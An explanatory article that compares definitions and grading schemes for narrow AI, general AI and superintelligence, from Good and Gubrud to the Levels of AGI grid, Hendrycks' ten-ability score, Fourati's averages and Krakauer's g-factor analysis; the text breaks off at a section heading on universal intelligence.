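# Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence: how they are distinguished, and why general AI has no agreed research agenda

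## What the three terms mean and where they came from

The terms narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence distinguish artificial intelligence (AI) systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. Narrow AI does one task or a limited family of tasks, however well. General AI, usually called AGI (artificial general intelligence), would match people across most cognitive tasks, roughly the work people do by thinking rather than with their hands. Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), would far surpass people across virtually all of those tasks. Researchers have pursued something like general AI since the 1950s, but they still disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify, whether any system already does, and what they would need to study to build one.

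A chess program is an example of narrow AI. What counts as an example of general AI depends on who is defining it. The most debated candidate in the autumn of 2026 was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he didn't tie the remark to a particular definition or test. All examples of superintelligence are hypothetical. One sketch, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, starts from a large number of AI systems, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating closely.

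Defining general AI (AGI) as AI that can match people leaves open which people. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Keep the Future Human* reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person could do. Two people can therefore agree on what a system does but disagree about whether it is AGI, because one compares it with an average office worker and the other with a whole faculty of professors.

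### How many tasks, and how well

"Narrow" refers to the range of tasks a system can do, so a narrow system can still be extremely strong. The three terms therefore do not form a single scale from weak to strong. Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids better than any human scientist. Neither can do the other's task, but IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* counts both as a narrow version of superhuman intelligence.

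The three terms differ in how many tasks a system can do (breadth) and how well it does them (level). Musser's examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* show that a system can be strong on one and weak on the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely construct an argument, yet they were general because one could ask them about nearly anything. The step from narrow to general AI is mostly a gain in breadth, while the step from general AI to superintelligence is a gain in level. General AI is the awkward term to define because it needs both a breadth ("most cognitive tasks") and a level ("match people"), and authors set the two independently.

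*Keep the Future Human* gives two reasons why "human level" is also imprecise. First, people differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work, so there is no single human level to reach. Second, abilities that tend to rise together in a person need not do so in a machine, so a system will probably be far better than people at some tasks while still worse at others. Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged. Some have responded by grading breadth and level separately, as a group at Google DeepMind did in 2023 with its *Levels of AGI*.

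### Why a language model strains the word "narrow"

People who used the older terms assumed that a system built for one task would do only that task. Large language models do not fit this assumption, and explaining why requires a few terms from machine learning.

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The computer takes an input, such as a text, an image or a list of amino acids, and combines it with the weights through long chains of multiplication, addition and some other simple operations to produce an output. Engineers find the weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand. They run examples through the model, score each output with a formula, work out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have improved the score, and adjust each weight accordingly. They repeat this an enormous number of times.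 The formula, called the training objective, is the only thing in this process that defines success.

The basic training objective of a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, is to predict the next token in a text, which may be a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, and zero when *p* is 1. Training lowers the average penalty over a vast body of text. Laboratories then train the model further with other objectives, but models trained almost entirely on next-token prediction already showed the broad abilities.

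Engineers trained AlphaFold to predict protein structures, which is also what biologists use it for. Language models are trained to predict the next word, but people use them for many other tasks. Knowing some chemistry makes it easier to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, and being able to follow an argument makes it easier to predict the next line of a proof. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, suggests for this reason that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a much broader capacity. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued that AGI was here, because the language models of the time did things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

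Human beings are a poor precedent for the claim that mastery of language brings every other ability with it. People who lose their language to brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and reasoning are at least partly separate in humans. Agüera y Arcas answers that LLMs have no clean separation between the two. That may be right, but it does not establish the claim, which is still in dispute. Even if the claim is false, ChatGPT is hard to classify, because it was trained on a single task and can do a great many others. It is narrow, like Deep Blue, if "narrow" means "trained for one task", but not if it means "able to do one task". Keep the Future Human deals with this problem by adding a further category, general-purpose AI, for systems that people can adapt to various tasks, including tasks outside their specific training. This category describes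 the breadth of a system's abilities but not their level.

### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. An agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. To make an agent out of a model, engineers wrap it in software called a harness, which passes the model its inputs, runs the tools it calls for (such as a web search or a program) and keeps a memory of earlier steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

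The harness, the software surrounding a model, can matter as much as the model itself. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without written instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. With one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%, according to the AGI Society. A benchmark score therefore describes a model and a harness together, and anyone who asks how general "the system" is first has to say how much of the surrounding software it includes.

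### Weak and strong AI are about something else

Many texts use "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and "strong AI" as another name for general AI. Keep the Future Human uses "weak AI" this way. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the two terms, meant something different by them. He used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, which he rejected. He used "weak AI" for the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds and testing ideas about them.

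Neither thesis concerns how many tasks a machine can do. A machine that matched people at every cognitive task but had no inner life would be general AI, and Searle's strong AI thesis would still be false. One can also imagine, though less easily, a machine that had a mind but could only play chess. Common definitions of general AI concern performance, not whether a machine has a mind.

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what others now call AGI, and contrasted it with "narrow AI". Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls two objections to this. Searle had already used the phrase for something else. Also, the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed insulting to the people who had built existing systems and an odd description of Deep Blue, which was strong at chess.

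### How the terms arose

John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. The early ambition was a thinking machine comparable to a human being, so researchers had no need for the word "general".

Superintelligence was defined long before general AI. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers both breadth (all intellectual activities) and level (far surpass). Good, a British mathematician and former colleague of Alan Turing, reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Others at the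 time doubted that even a machine of human intelligence was worth building. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. That was a guess, but the idea that human ability is not a natural stopping point has lasted.

Good also saw the difficulty with narrow success. A chess program might beat a grandmaster just by using a memorised opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory". Good therefore proposed shuffling the back-row pieces before each game so that memorised openings would not help.

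According to Pei Wang (2007) in *Artificial General Intelligence*, mainstream AI research moved in the 1970s and 1980s from general-purpose systems to special-purpose solutions for specific problems, partly because the original goal had proved so hard. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, was an early member of the group that objected to this shift.

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The phrase referred to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious", since what mattered for the military balance was whether they could replace people in tasks such as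 running a mine or planning a battle. This definition, much like OpenAI's later one, depends on whether a system can do people's work, and few AI researchers read it.

Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about systems with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Their working title, "Real AI", was sure to annoy people, so Goertzel asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned only some years later that Gubrud's paper had already used the term. The book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts the new term with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as medical diagnosis, driving or proving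 theorems. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this described the vast majority of the field.

The name was a protest, and people at the time understood it that way. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it expressed frustration with projects like Deep Blue and a wish to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI research then, took it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. Bryson has a point, since some of the supposedly frivolous work, such as research on games, later helped advance the whole field.

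About 40 researchers came to the first AGI workshop in 2006, and the group later founded a conference series in 2008, a journal in 2009 and a society. According to Wang, they believed that intelligence should be studied as a whole. They did not agree on how to define AGI or how to build it, and Wang writes, in a text last updated in February 2026, that the community still has not agreed on an objective or a technology.

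These researchers used "general" differently from how most people use it now. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI need not be able to solve every kind of problem, but must have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Their definition depends on what a system could learn. The popular definition requires that an AGI can already do whatever people can do, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

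The boundaries have since shifted in other ways. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and Mitchell observes that definitions of AGI gradually dropped the physical world, until the term meant a machine that could do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. General AI has also begun to merge with superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now say "AGI" mean ASI.

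"Superintelligence" reached a wide audience in 2014 through a book of that name by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built on Good. In 2026 the United States government gave almost the same word a quite different meaning. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026), defines the new term as whatever federal law already covers under the old one. It sets no threshold of ability, so a simple program that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription can qualify. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition reflecting the abilities of the most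 advanced systems.

In Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), the computer scientist Ambuj Tewari objects that this confuses a field of research with a hypothetical level of ability. Tewari cites Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, who compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". Russell doubted the label would catch on, and thought that if it did, it would lose its meaning, because AI systems are not superhuman in all the ways that matter.

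## Grading a system by the breadth and level of its abilities

Breadth and level are separate properties, so describing a system takes at least two grades, and someone has to set the thresholds on each scale. Several groups have tried to do this since 2023. They all compare machines with people, but they choose different people and tasks and combine the results in different ways. On one set of scores, the choice of average alone determines whether OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) is rated 57% of the way to general AI or at zero.

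### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known scheme comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They began by reviewing nine existing definitions. They set aside those that depend on how a system works inside, such as Searle's strong AI, because researchers have no agreed way to test a machine for a mind. They also disagreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who had called the language models of 2023 AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues thought that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough.

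The paper's own proposal is a grid whose rows are levels of performance. One column is for narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples date from 2023 and 2024.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
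| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
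| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | not yet achieved (this cell is superintelligence) |

A system at the 90th percentile does a task better than 90% of the comparison group. From level 2 upwards, that group consists of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This standard is much higher than "better than the average person", which a system could meet in Finnish translation with very little ability, because the average person cannot translate Finnish at all.

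A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In September 2023, the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks. Morris and colleagues therefore put them at level 1, "Emerging AGI", and thought level 2 best matched most earlier definitions of AGI.

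The weak point is the word "most", because Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people we call generally intelligent are also bad at some things. This share can matter more than the percentiles. A system might reach the 99th percentile on 85 tasks out of 100 and do no better than an unskilled person on the other 15. It would be a Virtuoso, one level below superintelligence, if the required share were 80%, but only Emerging if it were 90%.

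Morris and colleagues grade a system by what it could do, even if nobody uses it that way. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, while noting that many users got only Competent results because they struggled to write good instructions. Level 5, the top of the grid, requires a system only to beat every human, by however small a margin. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to "far surpass" the cleverest person, so a system could reach level 5 without meeting that older definition of superintelligence.

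### Generality in degrees

The grid has six rows but only two columns. A program that plays Go and a car that drives itself both go under "narrow", although driving involves a much wider mix of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how narrow or how general it is. Morris and colleagues would probably not dispute this, since they define generality as a range of tasks. Their columns just don't record it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades, with a G.0 below them for something that can do no task at all:

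- G.1, a single speciality: the system masters one task, such as one game, and cannot carry the ability over even to closely related ones.
- G.2, one task domain: it masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
- G.3, several task domains: it works successfully across domains that call on different abilities, for example language, logic and creative work.
- G.4, most task domains: it works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
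- G.5, full generality: it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, a distinction the grid doesn't make. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model from Anthropic that could operate a web browser and other tools, at G.3, though they rate Claude higher on other scales, such as how complex a goal it can pursue. The gap between "several domains" and "most domains" is so wide that systems can improve for years without moving up a level.

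The five grades of breadth also don't specify a level of performance. "Master" and "work successfully" could mean the 50th percentile or the 99th. One could combine the grades with the grid's levels of performance, but that would require an agreed list of domains, and nobody has settled what counts as one domain or one task.

### Economic value as the yardstick

The standard in OpenAI's charter is whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with no list of required abilities. Morris and colleagues see merit in this standard because it depends on what a system does rather than how it works, and because one can at least try to measure economic value.

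They also see two problems with using economic value as a measure. First, some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional sensitivity, have no clear price, though they may show up indirectly in a novel's sales or a chief executive's career. Second, a system produces economic value only once people put it to work. An AI legally barred from practising medicine would produce no value as a doctor, however good it was.

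The charter's sentence leaves open both which people the system must outperform and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. A system that could do all legal work but no cleaning would cover a larger share of wages than of hours. The sentence also doesn't exclude physical work, although Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closing of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not have robots in mind. Which work is economically valuable can also change, because the price of a task usually falls once a machine can do it cheaply, as happened with the arithmetic that offices once paid rooms full of clerks to do.

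Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's threshold best matches their Virtuoso level, two steps above Competent, the level that fits most other definitions of AGI. OpenAI could therefore build a system that counts as AGI by the standard of an average skilled adult years before it builds one that meets the definition in its own charter.

Some proposals use money itself as the measure. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million within several months. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. This seems to rule out profit as a definition, but it is a weaker objection to the definition in OpenAI's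 charter, since an iPhone does not outperform people at most kinds of work.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of more than 30 that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus, returned to defining AGI by cognitive abilities. Under their definition, an AGI at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. Physical skills do not count. The standard is one person, so a system need not combine the knowledge of every specialist.

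Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence, to decide which abilities such an adult has. The theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have followed this design since about 2000. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each 10% of the total.

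| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving problems of an unfamiliar kind | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
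| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling what one knows, fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perceiving, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

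The ten points for each ability are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the single point for adaptation. The adaptation test is based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right.

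These scores are for models that are no longer current. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. An earlier tally put GPT-5 at 58% because it counted five points for working memory, although the narrower scores for that ability add up to four.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than fixing a set of questions. People then judge, by hand or with the best tests available, whether a system can do the tasks. A company therefore can't simply train its model on the answers, but two careful graders may give the same model different scores.

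GPT-5's profile is jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. It could not learn something in one session and keep it for the next. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that engineers often hide such gaps with "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover a weakness and make the system look more general than it is. For example, a model that cannot store memories can still appear to remember a project if someone feeds it the whole record every time. This fails when a task runs for weeks, because the record becomes too long and takes too much computation to process. A search tool can likewise cover for unreliable recall.

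The warning is fair, but people use such aids too. Someone with a poor memory and a good notebook can do a demanding job. Whether a workaround counts as cheating depends on whether the grader wants to know what a system can get done or which human abilities it has.

A score of 100% is also harder to reach than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, and that by "well-educated" they do not mean having a college degree. Many graduates would also fall short of AGI, because they have forgotten their calculus and cannot repeat a rhythm by clapping.

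### What an average assumes

Adding up ten scores out of 10 gives the same result as averaging them as percentages. GPT-5's percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their arithmetic mean is 57. An arithmetic mean allows a strength to make up for a weakness, so 100% in mathematics and 0% in memory storage count the same as 50% in both.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence does not work this way, because abilities depend on each other and the weakest can hold back the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine with defective parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total, whereas Fourati changes how the average is calculated.

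The tool is the generalized mean. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ it is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the *n*th root:

M(0) = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

At *p* = −1 the generalised mean is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. If a system has only two abilities and scores 100 on one and 25 on the other, its arithmetic mean is 62.5, its geometric mean 50, its harmonic mean 40 and its minimum 25. A system that scored 62.5 on both would get 62.5 on all four measures.

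GPT-5's geometric mean is zero, because the calculation multiplies its ten scores together and one of them is zero. Fourati nevertheless reports 16%, working from the earlier 58% tally. The formula breaks down for a zero score when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶, which here means a millionth of full marks. The tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25, so the zero for memory storage cuts the result to roughly a quarter of what full marks would have given. A floor of one hundredth would have given 39%, and a floor of one trillionth 4%. Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence one could detect, but nobody measured it, and the 16% is mostly a product of that choice.

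To avoid betting on a single value of *p*, Fourati averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1:

Combined score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. These scores depend heavily on the range chosen for p. Over the negative half of the range, a single zero brings M(p) almost to zero, so any system with a zero in its profile can hardly score more than half its arithmetic mean, however good it is at everything else.

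Fourati supports the 24% figure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%, which are closer to 24% than to 58%. Similarly, GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a hard collection of reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and a slightly easier set would have matched a different average.

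It is better to judge an average by its assumptions. With the arithmetic mean, abilities are substitutes for one another, while with the geometric mean each is indispensable. In a thought experiment, Fourati raises GPT-5's score for memory storage from 0 to 30%, with its other scores unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises from 58% to 61%, and the geometric mean from zero to 55%. Which mean better describes the gain in generality depends on the work. Memory of yesterday's session hardly matters for answering separate exam questions, but it is almost essential for running a project over several months. A general system has to do both kinds of work, and no single value of *p* suits both.

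The stricter averages also depend heavily on how abilities are divided. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as placing memory storage and retrieval in a single broad factor. Merging the two turns GPT-5's scores of 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval into a single score of 20%, which raises its geometric mean across the resulting nine abilities from zero to 54%. Splitting abilities further has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scores 60% for auditory processing overall but zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling apart the sounds in words, and Fourati shows that a geometric mean taken within that ability falls almost to zero. The arithmetic mean is much less sensitive to such regrouping, which is an advantage.

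Reynolds keeps the weighted sum but rejects equal weights. People's reasoning scores predict their other scores better than their processing speed does, so Reynolds proposes giving more weight to the abilities most closely tied to the general factor in people. The suggested weights run from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed. Reynolds's main objection is that a system unable to retain anything lacks an essential part of intelligence. But the new weights would reduce memory storage from 10% of the total to 7%, and would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64%. No ability can be indispensable in a weighted sum, because the others can always make up for it.

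Reynolds's other proposal deals with the problem more directly, by testing the system again after delays and without outside aids. A model might score 70% on reasoning problems and then, in a new session a day later, only 30% on similar ones. A single round of testing would record only the 70%. The repeated tests would measure whether the profile of strengths and weaknesses keeps its shape, whether the system retains facts it was taught, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts. Evaluators would also have to compare the scores themselves, because the measure of shape is a correlation between earlier and later scores, and a model whose scores had all halved would still pass it perfectly.

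### Ten faculties and a sample of people

Hendrycks and colleagues set a human standard without giving the tests to a sample of people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, three of whom also helped write *Levels of AGI*, criticize earlier work for this, among other things. They propose a new list of abilities and a procedure for comparing systems with actual people.

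They divide cognition into ten faculties, eight of them basic. Perception takes in information, and generation produces speech, text, movements or actions on a computer. Attention, learning, memory and reasoning have their ordinary meanings. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that one doesn't know the answer. Executive functions include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

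Both this list and that of Hendrycks and colleagues draw on decades of research on the human mind and have ten items, but the items differ. This one adds separate faculties for learning, attention and metacognition, and has none for mathematics or for reading and writing. GPT-5 got 20 of its 57 points on the earlier list from full marks in those two areas. The new list also leaves out speed because that depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues want to report speed separately for every faculty.

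The procedure has three stages.

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private, so that the system cannot have met them in training, and have an independent party check both tasks and results. The tasks vary in format and difficulty, and include some that people find easy and machines find hard.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same access to tools. The sample should represent the adult population by demographic characteristics, but include only people who have at least finished upper secondary school, or high school in the United States.
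3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues keep the ten results separate, so they don't have to choose how to average them. They illustrate the method with three imaginary systems and do not grade a real one. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want to scrutinize such a system further, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

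The earlier grid in Levels of AGI compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the new procedure compares it with adults who finished school, so the same percentile means different things in each. On a test of advanced mathematics, the 90th percentile of mathematicians is a far higher bar than the 90th percentile of adults who finished school. Any claim that a system has reached "the 90th percentile of humans" therefore needs to specify the comparison group.

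Beating the median on all ten faculties is also harder than it sounds. Such a system does better than half the sample on each faculty, but that half differs from one faculty to the next. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true proportion is certainly higher, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others.

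For now, the main obstacle is a lack of tests. Burnell and colleagues found useful tests for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps elsewhere. Many good tests are also public, so models may have trained on them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the widest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues could calculate a total for GPT-5 because they were willing to use whatever tests were available and judge by hand, while DeepMind's stricter procedure requires tests that researchers have yet to write.

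Burnell and colleagues also chose to test whole systems, including built-in tools, rather than the bare model. Companies often keep the inner workings of their systems secret, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest, and people use the whole system anyway. They concede that this makes a model "more intelligent" when someone builds a better harness around it, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

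### Whether models' abilities rise and fall together

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a single underlying factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. Psychologists still argue about whether *g* is a real capacity of the mind or only a convenient summary of the correlations. On either view, "general" describes how people's scores on different tests correlate, not how many tasks a person can do, so it has a different meaning from the one in "general AI".

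Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in AI models by treating each model as a person taking an intelligence test and each benchmark as one part of the test. The study collected published scores for 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Developers rarely test a model on everything, so only 42% of the possible scores were available. Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare with one another, which gave 28 pairs. In every pair, models that did better on one benchmark tended to do better on the other. The average correlation was 0.82, out of a maximum of 1.

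Krakauer then applied principal component analysis to nineteen models with complete scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The combination would capture 100% of the variation if models differed only in overall strength, and only about 20% if the five benchmarks were unrelated. It captured 90%, whereas the equivalent figure for people is typically 40 to 60%.

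The large common factor in models' scores does not show that they have more general intelligence than people. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes the scores move together. A psychologist who tested toddlers and adults as one group would also find a huge common factor, mostly due to age. When Krakauer removed a steady improvement over time from the scores, the factor's share fell to 77%. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had found 66%. These figures are still above the usual human range, but a high number is also to be expected because language models train on much the same internet text and laboratories work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to say that the models had "achievement" rather than intelligence, much as an exam result reflects what a student has studied.

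The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing periods on four benchmarks. The common factor accounted for 79% of the variation among models released up to February 2023, 92% in the following year or so, 80% in the middle of 2024 and 64% from September 2024. In that last period, companies began to release models trained specifically in step-by-step reasoning. Krakauer suggests that models then started to specialise, with some pulling ahead in difficult mathematics and science while others remained better at recalling facts.

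That may be what happened, but the numbers are weak evidence for it, because the 79% rests on three models and the 64% on four. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing pool, the factor's share on the same four benchmarks fell only slightly, from a peak of 95.5% to a final 93.3%. Krakauer describes the results as provisional for the same reason.

Krakauer's evidence for specialised abilities beneath the general one needs similar caution. After subtracting the common factor, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, as these did, whatever is left after removing it must roughly cancel out, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level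 science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This suggests two different kinds of strength, though again from only 19 models.

The strength of a common factor would not show how general any of these models is. This method cannot detect an ability that every model lacks, because there are no differences to correlate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, and a population of models that all scored zero there could still show a near-perfect common factor. The factor can also weaken while the models improve. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% for models released up to March 2024 to 80% for those released in the following months, while the factor's share of the variation fell from 92% to 77%.

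## Measuring intelligence across all possible tasks, and whether human intelligence is general

The grading schemes of the past few years are all based on either a list of human abilities or the work that employers pay people to do. An older proposal came from Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, who had already worked out much of the underlying theory. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), scores an agent on every task that a computer program could set it, and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, but the mathematics shows where a judgement about generality depends on someone's choice of tasks.

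### A score over every computable environment

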